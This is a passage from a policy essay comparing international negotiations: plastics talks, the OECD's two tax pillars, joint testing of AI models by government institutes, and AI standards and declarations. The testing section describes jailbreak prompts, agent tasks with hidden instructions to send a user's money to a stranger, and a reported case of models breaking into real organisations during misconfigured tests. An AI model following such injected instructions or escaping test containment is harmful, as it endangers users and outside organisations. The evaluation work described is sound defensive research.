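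The next version moved further towards the oil producers' position. *A Gut Punch*, a press release of 2 December 2026 from the American campaign group Ocean Conservancy, quotes a clause that excludes the production of plastic polymers from the treaty, although some of its words are still in brackets. The text also adds details on a fund to help countries comply, but the fund is in brackets too. Ocean Conservancy calls the text a disgrace, while acknowledging that the chair has to find something every country can accept. The heads of delegations are due to meet again in January, before the formal session in Nairobi in March.

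### Why two texts passed and two did not

The talks differed in many ways at once.

| | Ozone, 1987 | Trade, 1991 | Plastics, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of no agreement | Ozone loss that would harm every country | Expensive subsidies and a possible tariff war | More pollution, but no lost sales for oil producers |
| Reward for joining | Trade with members, and later a fund | Secure access to the largest markets | No agreed fund |
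| Largest states | United States in favour of deep cuts, EC willing to make smaller ones | United States and EC both wanted a deal but disagreed on farming | United States and major oil producers against production limits |
| Timing of the text | More than four months before the final conference | Two years before the final deal | In the last days of the session |

The plastics talks probably differed from the other two mainly in what governments stood to lose if the talks failed. In the trade talks, the EC had reasons to reform its farm policy because it had a budget problem and faced American tariffs. An oil producer that blocks limits on plastic keeps its market. A better-worded draft would not change that incentive, but money might, as it did for China and India in the ozone talks. The sums would have to be much larger to cover lost oil sales as well as new equipment.

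Trade restrictions would also be harder to use in a plastics treaty. Rich countries bought refrigerators and electronics from countries that might have stayed out of the ozone treaty, but they could do without those imports. Plastic is in most traded goods and their packaging, so a general ban would also hurt the countries that imposed it. A narrower ban, for example on a few products, would hurt them less but put less pressure on countries outside the treaty.

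Timing is the one item in the table that a drafter can largely control. Governments had months to consult their ministries, industries and one another about Tolba's and Dunkel's texts, and to reopen the parts they could not accept. In Geneva in 2025, delegates had a day or two to respond to texts that dropped a main demand of many governments. More time might not have saved those texts, but it would have made it easier to learn which objections were final.

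Cordano's early drafts will provide a partial test. Governments will have had the latest version for more than three months when they meet in Nairobi, so if they reject it, lack of time is unlikely to be the reason. If they adopt a version that leaves out production, the chair will have secured an agreement, but countries could comply fully while the world makes more plastic every year.

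## Two tax proposals from one OECD secretariat

The ozone, trade and plastics talks had different drafters, members and subjects, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Talks on company tax allow a closer comparison. The secretariat of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drafted two proposals for the same group of governments, which decides by consensus. One, Pillar One, needs a treaty that the governments have still not adopted. More than 60 countries have written the other, Pillar Two, into their own laws.

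The group, called the Inclusive Framework on Base Erosion and Profit Shifting, includes many countries outside the OECD and some territories with their own tax systems, such as Jersey. It had 137 members in 2020 and 147 in January 2026.

### Why countries undercut one another

A company that operates in several countries has some choice about where its profits appear. For example, a subsidiary in a low-tax country can own the brand and charge the rest of the group for using it.

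Suppose companies can book 200 of profit in either of two countries, A and B. They choose the one with the lower tax rate, or split the profit equally if the rates are the same. The table shows the tax each country collects.

| | B charges 15% | B charges 10% |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 15%** | 15, 15 | 0, 20 |
| **A charges 10%** | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

Each country collects more by charging 10 per cent, whatever the other does, so each collects 10 when it could have collected 15. If one then cut its rate to 6 per cent, it would collect 12. This is the same free-rider problem as in the first section's pollution game, so an unenforced promise to charge 15 per cent would not last. Real tax rates fall more slowly than in this example because factories and staff are harder to move than a brand.

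Governments also disagreed about who should tax companies that sell online. Tax treaties generally let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. Some governments got around this rule with digital services taxes, which apply to revenue from activities such as online advertising. Horobin and Gottlieb (2021) report in *Global corporate tax deal gets support from 136 countries* that the United States considered these taxes discriminatory.

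In their May 2019 work programme, the members warned that more countries would act alone if the talks failed, according to KPMG's *OECD consultation on a unified approach to taxing the digital economy* (2019). In the voting models, governments accept a wider range of proposals when the status quo is getting worse. But the expected damage from failed talks was uneven, because most of the companies affected by digital taxes were American.

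### From three proposals to one draft

By 2019 members had put forward three ways to give more taxing rights to the countries where companies have customers. One was based on the value users create, for example by posting on social media. Another was based on the brands and customer data a company builds up in a market. The third was based on sustained business activity in a market, even without an office there. Because the members wanted a solution by the end of 2020, they needed to agree on an outline by January 2020, according to the OECD's *Secretariat Proposal for a “Unified Approach” under Pillar One* (2019).

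The secretariat published its own draft on 9 October 2019. IAS Plus' *Proposal issued for unified approach to certain tax challenges of digitalization* (2019) explains that the draft tried to harmonise parts of the three proposals. The accounting firm EY pointed out in *The OECD takes next step on BEPS 2.0* (2019) that it did not represent the members' consensus view. The secretariat followed it with a paper on a minimum tax, which France and Germany had proposed the year before.

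In January 2020 the members agreed to negotiate on both pillars. That October the OECD released detailed blueprints, which the members called a solid foundation for a future agreement. The members moved the deadline to mid-2021 because COVID-19 and political differences had slowed the talks, according to the OECD's *International community renews commitment to address tax challenges from digitalisation*.

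The most serious disagreement was with the United States. In December 2019 the first Trump administration had asked for Pillar One to be optional for companies, which few other governments would accept. The Biden administration dropped this demand in early 2021. It then proposed that Pillar One cover only about 100 of the largest and most profitable companies, whatever their industry, and that the minimum tax be at least 15 per cent.

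On 1 July 2021, 130 members joined a statement on both pillars. By 8 October, 136 of the 140 members had joined the final version. Fibre2Fashion's *Major reform in global tax system finalised for digital age* (2021) lists Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka as the four that had not joined, and Estonia, Hungary and Ireland as late joiners. Ireland, whose main company tax rate was 12.5 per cent, agreed after the wording changed from "at least 15 per cent" to "15 per cent".

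The four did not stop the other 136 because the statement was a political commitment that each member could join or decline.

### Why Pillar One needed the United States

Pillar One would apply to groups with sales above €20 billion and profits above 10 per cent of sales. Countries where such a group has customers would gain the right to tax a quarter of its profit above that 10 per cent.

Suppose a group has sales of €50 billion and profits of €10 billion. Its profits above 10 per cent of sales come to €5 billion, and a quarter of that is €1.25 billion. A country with 8 per cent of the group's sales could tax €100 million of this and, at a rate of 25 per cent, would collect €25 million. The countries that already tax this profit would have to give up their claim to it, or the group would be taxed twice, so most of the revenue gained by one government would be lost by others. The OECD's *International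 community strikes a ground-breaking tax deal for the digital age* put the total profit to be reallocated at more than $125 billion a year.

A country cannot introduce such a tax alone without breaking its existing tax treaties. *OECD announces international agreement on taxation*, a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, explains that governments planned to change these treaties through a single multilateral agreement. Under the text published in October 2023, the agreement would take effect only after at least 30 countries, together home to at least 60 per cent of the groups covered, had ratified it. Nearly half of these groups were American, so the agreement could not take effect without the United States. American ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, where President Biden's party held about half the seats.

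The treaty did not reach the Senate. In June 2024 the members considered a revised text, and one objected for two reasons, according to an OECD report to finance ministers (2025). Governments had not yet agreed on a linked plan for a simpler way to calculate profits from routine marketing and distribution, which matters most to countries with small tax administrations. Another member had also accepted the text while reserving its position on whether to sign. The objector could reasonably wonder why it should give up a demand for the sake of a treaty that might never take effect.

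The members had to adopt the text before any country could sign it (EY, 2025). A single objection was therefore enough to stop the treaty in 2024, although the political statement in 2021 had gone ahead without four members.

The United States has also resisted digital taxes by relying on tariffs and threatening a retaliatory tax, according to Armitage and Perez (2026) in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. If this pressure works, the United States has less reason to share taxing rights in exchange for an end to digital taxes.

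### Collecting what another country leaves

Pillar Two sets a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for groups with annual revenue above €750 million. The OECD calls it a common approach that countries "may elect to implement". Under the 2021 statement, a member that doesn't introduce it must still accept that other members may.

Suppose a group has its head office in country P and a subsidiary in country L. The subsidiary earns 100 and pays 5 in tax, which is 10 short of the minimum. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026), an advisers' guide, sets out the order in which countries may collect the missing 10:

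1. L may collect it with a domestic top-up tax.
2. If L does not, P may collect it from the head office.
3. If P does not either, other countries where the group operates may share it among themselves under a backstop rule.

| Who has introduced the rules | L collects | P collects | Others collect | The group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Only other countries | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
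| P, but not L | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| L | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Once P or enough other countries have the rules, L can no longer attract the group with its low rate. If L doesn't collect the 10, another government will. P can't protect its companies by staying out either, if they operate in countries with the backstop.

Members of the ozone treaty would have lost trade by restricting it, but a country that collects a top-up tax gains revenue, so other governments have good reason to believe it will collect the tax.

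This helps explain why the minimum tax spread without a treaty. The EU adopted it in December 2022, even though its tax laws require unanimity. By January 2025, 55 jurisdictions were applying the tax or planned to do so from 2024 or 2025, and another 10 had taken concrete steps towards it, according to the OECD's report to finance ministers. Other countries went ahead even though Congress never changed American law to match, including while the Biden administration supported the deal.

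Many countries chose to collect the money themselves. By March 2025 the Inclusive Framework had recorded 30 domestic top-up taxes that met its provisional test and 29 national rules for taxing head offices, according to RegFollower (2025), a tax news service.

Countries can still compete on tax, because they can undercut one another down to 15 per cent and because part of the profit linked to staff, buildings and machinery is exempt from the top-up. If this exemption covers 20 of the subsidiary's 100 in profit, the top-up is 10 per cent of the remaining 80, or 8.

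The rules also treat some subsidies better than a low tax rate. Suppose L charges the full 15 but pays the company a cash credit of 5. If the rules count the credit as a tax cut, the company has paid 10 and owes a top-up of 5. But they count certain refundable credits as income, so the rate becomes 15 divided by 105, or 14.3 per cent. The top-up is then 0.75, and the company pays 10.75 after the credit. Pillar Two therefore does more to stop countries from attracting paper profits than to stop them from paying for real investment.

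### An exemption for American companies

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the global tax deal had no force in the United States. His government threatened tariffs against countries that collected the new tax from American companies, according to cash.ch's *Änderungen an globale Mindeststeuer nach Bedenken der USA*, a Reuters report in German. Congress also considered higher taxes on investors from those countries. In June 2025 the G7, a group of rich democracies, agreed to exempt American multinationals from parts of the rules, and Congress dropped the proposed tax increase.

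All 147 members of the Inclusive Framework accepted a version of this exemption on 5 January 2026. The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* presents it as available to any country whose own system meets minimum requirements. Only the United States qualified on that date, according to the accounting network RSM (2026).

For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the exemption removes the second and third steps for groups with American head offices. In the example, if P is the United States, L can still collect the missing 10, but no other country can if L doesn't.

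The United States has its own minimum tax of about 14 per cent on its companies' foreign profits, but it averages the tax that a group pays across countries. Suppose an American group earns 100 in a country that charges 25 per cent and 100 in one that charges 3 per cent. It pays 28 on 200, an average of 14 per cent, so it owes the United States little or nothing more. Before the exemption, other countries could have collected 12 on the profit taxed at 3 per cent, but now only the low-tax country can.

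That country might want to exempt American groups but still tax German ones, because Germany would otherwise collect the missing tax. New guidance makes this harder. According to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026), a tax that applies only to groups facing a top-up abroad will generally not count towards the 15 per cent. Germany could then collect its top-up as well, so the German group would pay twice. A low-tax country that wants its tax to count has to tax American groups too.

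The United States largely rewrote a deal that other countries had already adopted. Finance News Network's *Global Tax Deal Revised with US Concerns Addressed* reports that Washington pressed reluctant countries to accept the change. Under the original rules, a government could not protect its companies by staying out of the deal, but the revised deal exempts American companies, so this no longer holds for them.

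However, the United States did not get everything it might have wanted. It accepted that domestic top-up taxes come first. Foreign groups that own companies through an American subsidiary also remain within the rules, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* (2026). Some special treatment was always likely, because the 2021 statement had left open how the American minimum tax would fit with the new rules.

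The United States could obtain the exemption without a veto because it could threaten countries that collected the tax. Pillar Two provides a remedy when a government refuses to collect the tax, but not when a government punishes others for collecting it. A country that expected to raise $1 billion from American groups and lose $3 billion to American tariffs would be better off giving up the tax. Smaller countries usually cannot make such a threat.

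Other governments may now ask for the same treatment, and Brazil is already seeking it, according to International Tax Review. Each additional exemption would leave fewer groups subject to the second and third steps. International Tax Review also reports that Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's tax commissioner, defended the American exemption as having "many benefits" despite its drawbacks. The January package provides for a later review of whether the arrangement treats members fairly. Critics quoted by RegFollower (2026) expect reform to shift to the UN, where governments are negotiating a separate tax convention.

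So far there is much better evidence that countries have adopted the common rules than that they comply with them or that the rules have had an effect. Countries have mostly assessed for themselves whether their laws follow the rules, and the members did not publish their method for reviewing one another's laws until September 2026. The OECD's *Addressing the tax challenges arising from the digitalisation of the economy* (2021) estimated that the minimum tax would raise around $150 billion a year, but the figure predates both the final rules and the exemption.

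### What the secretariat added

The main ideas came from governments. Members had made the three proposals that the secretariat merged in 2019, France and Germany had called for a minimum tax, and the United States chose the roughly 100 companies that Pillar One would cover. By Pollack's standard of uniqueness, the secretariat deserves little credit for the content.

The secretariat's drafting may have saved time. In October 2020 the two pillars had detailed texts but no political agreement. When the American position changed a few months later, governments could bargain over the rate and the list of companies without first designing the system, and 130 of them had agreed by July 2021. Governments might have produced such texts themselves, but the members' three competing proposals suggest that this would have taken longer.

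The secretariat's technical work probably mattered more for the minimum tax after 2021. Suppose L calculates that a subsidiary has paid 15 per cent, while P uses a different definition of profit and calculates 12 per cent. P will charge 3 per cent that L considers already paid. All the countries that collect the tax gain by using the same definitions, so this is a coordination problem. The OECD publishes the common rules, a standard tax return and a list of qualifying national laws, all of which the members approve. A single government could write such rules, but others might suspect it of favouring its own companies.

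The same secretariat worked on both pillars, so better drafting is unlikely to explain why they fared so differently. Pillar One mostly moves tax revenue from some governments to others and needs the consent of the country with the most to lose. Pillar Two raises money for governments that introduce it, and each can do so through its own parliament. Because these differences occur together, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

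Governments accepted the two pillars as a package, and a package can leave every government better off only if all of it takes effect. A government that wanted the new taxing rights and put up with the minimum tax to get them has so far received only the minimum tax. Such governments may be warier of the next joint text as a result.

They may soon have one to consider. In April 2026 an OECD official reported "increased interest" in the stalled talks on digital taxation (Bloomberg Law, *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says*, 2026). On 30 October the OECD said that members had asked it to plan further work on the subject (Pinner, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, 2026). If the plan again moves taxing rights between countries, it will again need a treaty, which the United States can still refuse to ratify.

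## Shared testing of AI models by government institutes

The government institutes that test advanced AI models need common definitions, because two institutes can test the same model and report different scores. The OECD has a permanent staff to write common definitions of profit, but the institutes have no comparable staff. They coordinate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which resembles the informal organisations described in the first section.

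### Ten members and a coordinator

Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was first called, in San Francisco in November 2024. They send technical bodies, such as the UK AISI, rather than diplomats. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out plans for research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of other countries. Its wording is cautious. Members "plan" or "intend" to do things, often only "as appropriate".

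The mission statement sets up no secretariat, budget or voting rule. The US institute became the first chair, and members were still to discuss the Network's governance and structure at the launch meeting, according to a fact sheet on the launch (2024) from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Members may have settled these matters since without publishing the result.

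In December 2025 the members adopted the Network's present name, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release from the British technology ministry DSIT, attributes the change to members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. UK AISI said the coordinator would lead the work of turning shared lessons into detailed guidance in 2026. The UK can therefore organise the drafting, but none of these texts gives it the power to adopt guidance for the other members or make them follow it. It is also a member with its own methods to promote, so it resembles a government holding the EU's rotating presidency more than a neutral secretariat.

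All ten members agreed to the mission statement, and later documents refer to "consensus" without making clear whether that means unanimity. The difference may matter less here than in a treaty negotiation, because members can list a disputed point as an open question and publish the rest. The guidance is also voluntary, so a member gives up little by not blocking it.

### One model, three sets of scores

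The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot exercise in October and November 2024, just before the launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model (a system trained to produce text) that Meta developed and lets anyone download. One test consisted of school maths problems. Another used questions about short texts, including some with no answer, to see whether the model would make one up. The table shows the scores reported in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

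| Institute | Maths (% correct) | Reading (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

In the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their programs differed in how they picked out the final answer and how long an answer they allowed. After they corrected these differences, the gap nearly disappeared. This was an easy coordination problem because no institute had anything to gain from keeping its own version.

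The reading scores differed because the US institute wrote more prescriptive instructions, spent time improving them and had the model reason step by step, while the other two institutes used basic instructions. The US approach comes closer to measuring the most a model can do, but basic instructions may better show what a casual user would get. Neither approach is a mistake, so the institutes cannot decide which to use just by sharing code.

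The choice could matter a great deal if governments acted on the scores. Suppose three governments agree to restrict any model that scores above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill, and their institutes' results differ as much as they did in the reading test. Only the United States would restrict the model, although all three governments had kept to the agreement.

The US institute also tested the model's knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

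### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in English also refuse them in other languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran the tests on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. The tests were in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

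The full test had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts in all, and their staff checked the answers in languages they knew.

On average, these human raters found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

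A third model also graded every answer, and its grades differed from the human raters' on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreements were over answers in which the tested model gave a warning and then provided harmful information anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The grading model rated the answer acceptable because it was factual and included a warning, while the human rater thought it encouraged the test.

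Sometimes the right answer depended on the country. The Canadian raters pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* did not test for a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. To solve this, the institutes would have to agree on whose law applies or write a different prompt for each country, because better translation would not help.

### Testing agents without the United States

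The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can carry out tasks using tools such as email or a web browser. Singapore led one of its two parts and the UK led the other. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

Singapore's part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, using simulated tools so that they could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a hidden instruction while doing them, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. In a third group, the agent had to notice a risk for itself, such as a password in a post it was asked to publish.

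The larger model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 per cent. In the previous exercise, some categories had reached about 99 per cent. Seah and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to achieve in agents, but the comparison is weak because the models and topics differed. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly, so a low pass rate does not always mean it did something dangerous.

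The institutes also had to decide what counted as harm. They were unsure, for example, whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without first anonymising it. The answer determines whether an agent that completes the task passes or fails. The models used as graders were no more reliable here than in the second exercise. One model's grades differed from those of human raters in about 23 per cent of cases, and the other's in about 28 per cent. Both classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

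Drawing on lessons from the second exercise, members used two grading models instead of one and hid the models' verdicts from the human raters. Vij and colleagues had also recommended running each test several times, but the main results for fraud and leaks still came from a single run. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between languages mean little.

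In the British part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two other models on 119 hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), hardly helped. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. More randomness in the output reduced one model's success, but the published accounts disagree about which one. The full report, by Seah and colleagues, identifies it as Model E, while UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, names Model F. The summary is probably wrong, because the full report has detailed results for Model E. Outsiders would struggle to catch such an error because both models are anonymous.

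The United States apparently did not take part. Seah and colleagues name nine participants, which are all the Network's members except the United States. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives the same list in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The United States is also missing from the published lists for the second exercise. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten countries but does not list them, and the figure may be the number of Network members.

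The US institute did contribute indirectly. The hacking tests used its version of Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks, according to a footnote in the full report. The institute also stayed in the Network and hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where members discussed their first joint principles.

### What members agreed and what they left open

Members published these principles in February 2026. The table groups the main points from UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* by subject.

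| Subject | Agreed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide what a test is for before running it | Whether a test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm |
| Reporting | Explain methods so that others can repeat the test, and state the main findings in plain language | What to keep secret, and how flexible report templates should be |
| Quality | Check results for errors even when resources are limited, and report uncertainty | What to put first when money and staff are short |
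| Scope | Consider different languages and cultures | How to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it |

Members also agreed that testers should choose methods that fit the question they are asking, whether that is the most a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use. This addresses the disagreement in the pilot over how to interpret scores by asking testers to explain their choice, without requiring them all to make the same one.

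The American account puts more emphasis on national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and says it reflects much of the US institute's work, including its draft guide to automated tests. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, says it takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. It also intends to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Advocating for those interests is compatible with seeking common methods, since every institute gains from a shared method, though the one already using it has the least to change.

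In July 2026 the members of the Network (NAAIMES) completed a longer guide, *Best Practice* (2026). It builds on the American draft and adds British advice on getting the best performance out of a model and Singaporean advice on testing applications. It mentions both Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, and Moonshot, which Singapore used in the joint exercises, so members did not have to choose between them.

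The guide gives more practical advice than the February principles. For example, it recommends using separate questions for the final result, because testers often try several versions of their instructions to see which works best. If they try twenty versions on the same questions and report the highest score, some of that score will be luck. With 200 questions, a tester might use about five to explore, 145 to improve the instructions and 50 for the reported score. The guide also advises testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a sample of answers, and to record which company's servers ran the model, since the same model can perform differently on different servers.

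But the guide covers only automated tests. It leaves out agents, deliberate attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. In 2024 members had planned to develop shared ways to interpret results, which governments would need before they could respond to a result in the same way. According to the guide, automated tests are likely to be among the first that new testing organisations run. They are probably also the easiest to agree on.

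Individual members have meanwhile written about the open questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists papers by Singapore on testing whole systems, Canada on what to disclose and France on how to set priorities. Writing separately is quicker than negotiating a joint text, but each paper gives one institute's opinion, which the others have not committed to.

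The joint guide is for outside organisations that test models for governments and companies. Its publication shows that members could adopt a text, but the guide is too recent to show whether testers will follow it.

### Common methods, secret results and joint action

A drafter can help shared testing most by proposing common methods, because institutes want comparable scores and a published draft can give them one version to agree on. Members plan to work on agents next. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, so a joint text could cover common rules for keeping agents contained.

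Sharing unreleased models and sensitive results requires trust as well as a common method. In the first two exercises, the institutes used only models that anyone could download, so no developer had to reveal confidential information. A developer might hesitate to give ten governments access to a model before release, especially if some of them support its competitors. Governments may also not want others to know which weaknesses they have found, because the same discovery can help defend a computer network or attack one.

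Adding members also raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each institute holding a secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 4 per cent with two institutes and about 18 per cent with ten. A secretariat could write rules on storage and access, but governments would still have to trust one another to follow them.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), Canada's institute proposes different levels of disclosure. Testers would keep methods for defeating safeguards out of public reports but could pass them securely to developers or government institutes, including the Network's members. The proposal is not an agreed rule. When the United States launched the Network, it also set up a domestic taskforce on the national security risks of AI, which includes the Defense Department and the National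 Security Agency. The taskforce's most sensitive results seem unlikely to go to all ten Network members.

Acting on a bad result is even harder, because one country alone may not be able to make the developer fix the model. Suppose a test finds a dangerous flaw that would cost the developer 30 units to fix. Sales in each of three countries are worth 20 units to the developer, and each country can block the model until the flaw is fixed. If only one country does so, the developer loses 20 units, which is less than the cost of the fix. If two do so, it would lose 40, so it fixes the flaw.

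If a country expects no others to block the model, it would gain nothing by giving up access alone. If it expects exactly one other country to act, joining in would be enough to get the model repaired, which makes this an assurance problem. But if two others are already blocking the model, the third can keep using it and still get the repaired version later, so it has a reason to free-ride.

A joint text could reduce the risk of acting alone if its restrictions started only once two countries had agreed to impose them. It would not settle which two should go without the model. The developer's home country might oppose any restriction, since it stands to lose jobs and tax revenue as well. The Network's published guidance does not cover these problems, and its members are technical institutes that may have no authority to block a model.

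### Agreements between two parties

Some of the trust problems are easier for two governments to solve than for a larger group. The United Kingdom and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test AI models together. That August, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. Around the same time, these two institutes and Singapore's were running the Network's pilot on a model that had been public for months.

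Bilateral agreements involve fewer parties, so they can be more specific about who may see a model and what the testers may publish. But a developer that grants access voluntarily can later refuse it, and an agreement between two institutes gives the others no right to the results. Ten institutes would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and those with little to offer in return would probably be left out.

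Pairs of institutes can also develop methods that others use later. Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents could do routine work without leaking data, using 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service. Singapore AISI reports that agents sometimes completed a task correctly but still mishandled data, so a test that checked only task completion would have missed the problem. The British and American institutes wrote a joint paper on how to examine records of what a model did during a test, and the Network's guide refers testers to it for more detail.

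Methods can spread this way because they remain just as useful after others copy them. But an institute that gained access to an unreleased model by promising confidentiality cannot share that access with the other members unless the developer agrees, even if the Network's guidance recommends sharing.

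## Common AI standards and commitments

The Network's guidance is for organisations that test models. Governments have also tried to agree on rules for the companies that build models, through established international organisations and through declarations that a few leaders drew up among themselves.

### Five processes in standing organisations

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications.

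| Process | Who writes the draft | Who can block it | What members adopted | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | A committee of governments, with OECD staff and outside experts | Any member government | Principles in 2019, revised in 2024 | OECD staff report on governments' progress |
| G7 Hiroshima code for AI developers | G7 governments, and OECD staff for the reporting form | Any G7 government | A code in 2023, a reporting form in 2025 | Nobody, since companies report on themselves |
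| ISO/IEC standards | Experts from national standards bodies | More than a quarter of those voting | A standard for managing AI in 2023, among others | Private auditors, if a company hires them |
| ITU recommendations | Study groups of governments and companies | An objection sends the draft back for more talks | Recommendation F.748.44 on benchmarks, among others | Nobody |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain | No single government, because the General Assembly can vote | A resolution in 2025 | Nobody, since it sets no rules for AI |

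The OECD adopts recommendations by mutual agreement. A member can abstain without blocking a recommendation, which then does not apply to that member. China is not a member, but in June 2019 it and the other G20 countries endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The broad wording made this easy, since a government can support AI that is safe, transparent and respectful of human rights without changing any of its laws.

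The Hiroshima code is more specific, listing eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting serious weaknesses. For more than a year, nobody had a standard way to find out whether companies were doing these things. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions and the OECD publishes the answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Readers can now compare what the companies claim, but nobody audits the answers, and a company that doesn't report faces no penalty.

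The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, some of them private. A draft standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 participating members vote, a draft passes by 23 to 7 but fails by 22 to 8. Neither the American nor the Chinese body can block a standard alone. They have given up less than it seems, because no government has to use the resulting standard.

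The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI is best known for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage the AI they build or use. Auditors can certify that a company follows it. They check, for example, that the company has a process for assessing risks, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

The ITU's Recommendation F.748.44 gives criteria for benchmarking foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. Under the ITU's usual procedure for technical texts, a draft passes if nobody raises a substantive objection during a final four-week comment period. Silence also counts as consent in van Elteren and Kleshnina's model of consensus, but here a government may be silent only because it has no expert to read the draft. Testers who want an international method can now choose between the ITU's and the Network's. If the two methods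 produce different scores, both become weaker focal points.

### The United Nations panel

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members promised to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details. Their diplomats published a first draft in March 2025 and revised it several times, and the General Assembly adopted the result without a vote that August. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without prescribing policy. It does not cover military uses of AI.

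The United States later objected to the panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly nevertheless approved its members by 117 votes to 2.

But the panel cannot make American developers share what they know. Elbalad News (2026) reports that in September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to its work. If they decline, the panel will have to rely largely on published research.

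The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and New York is to host the next in 2027. Under the 2025 resolution, the two co-chairs summarise the discussion, so governments do not have to accept or reject a common text at each session. This makes it easier for them to attend, but it also means the sessions do not commit them to anything.

### The September call

A few leaders can write a declaration much faster than 190 governments can, because a leader who dislikes it can decline to sign. On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the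 European Commission.

The leaders call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model's abilities pass a certain threshold.

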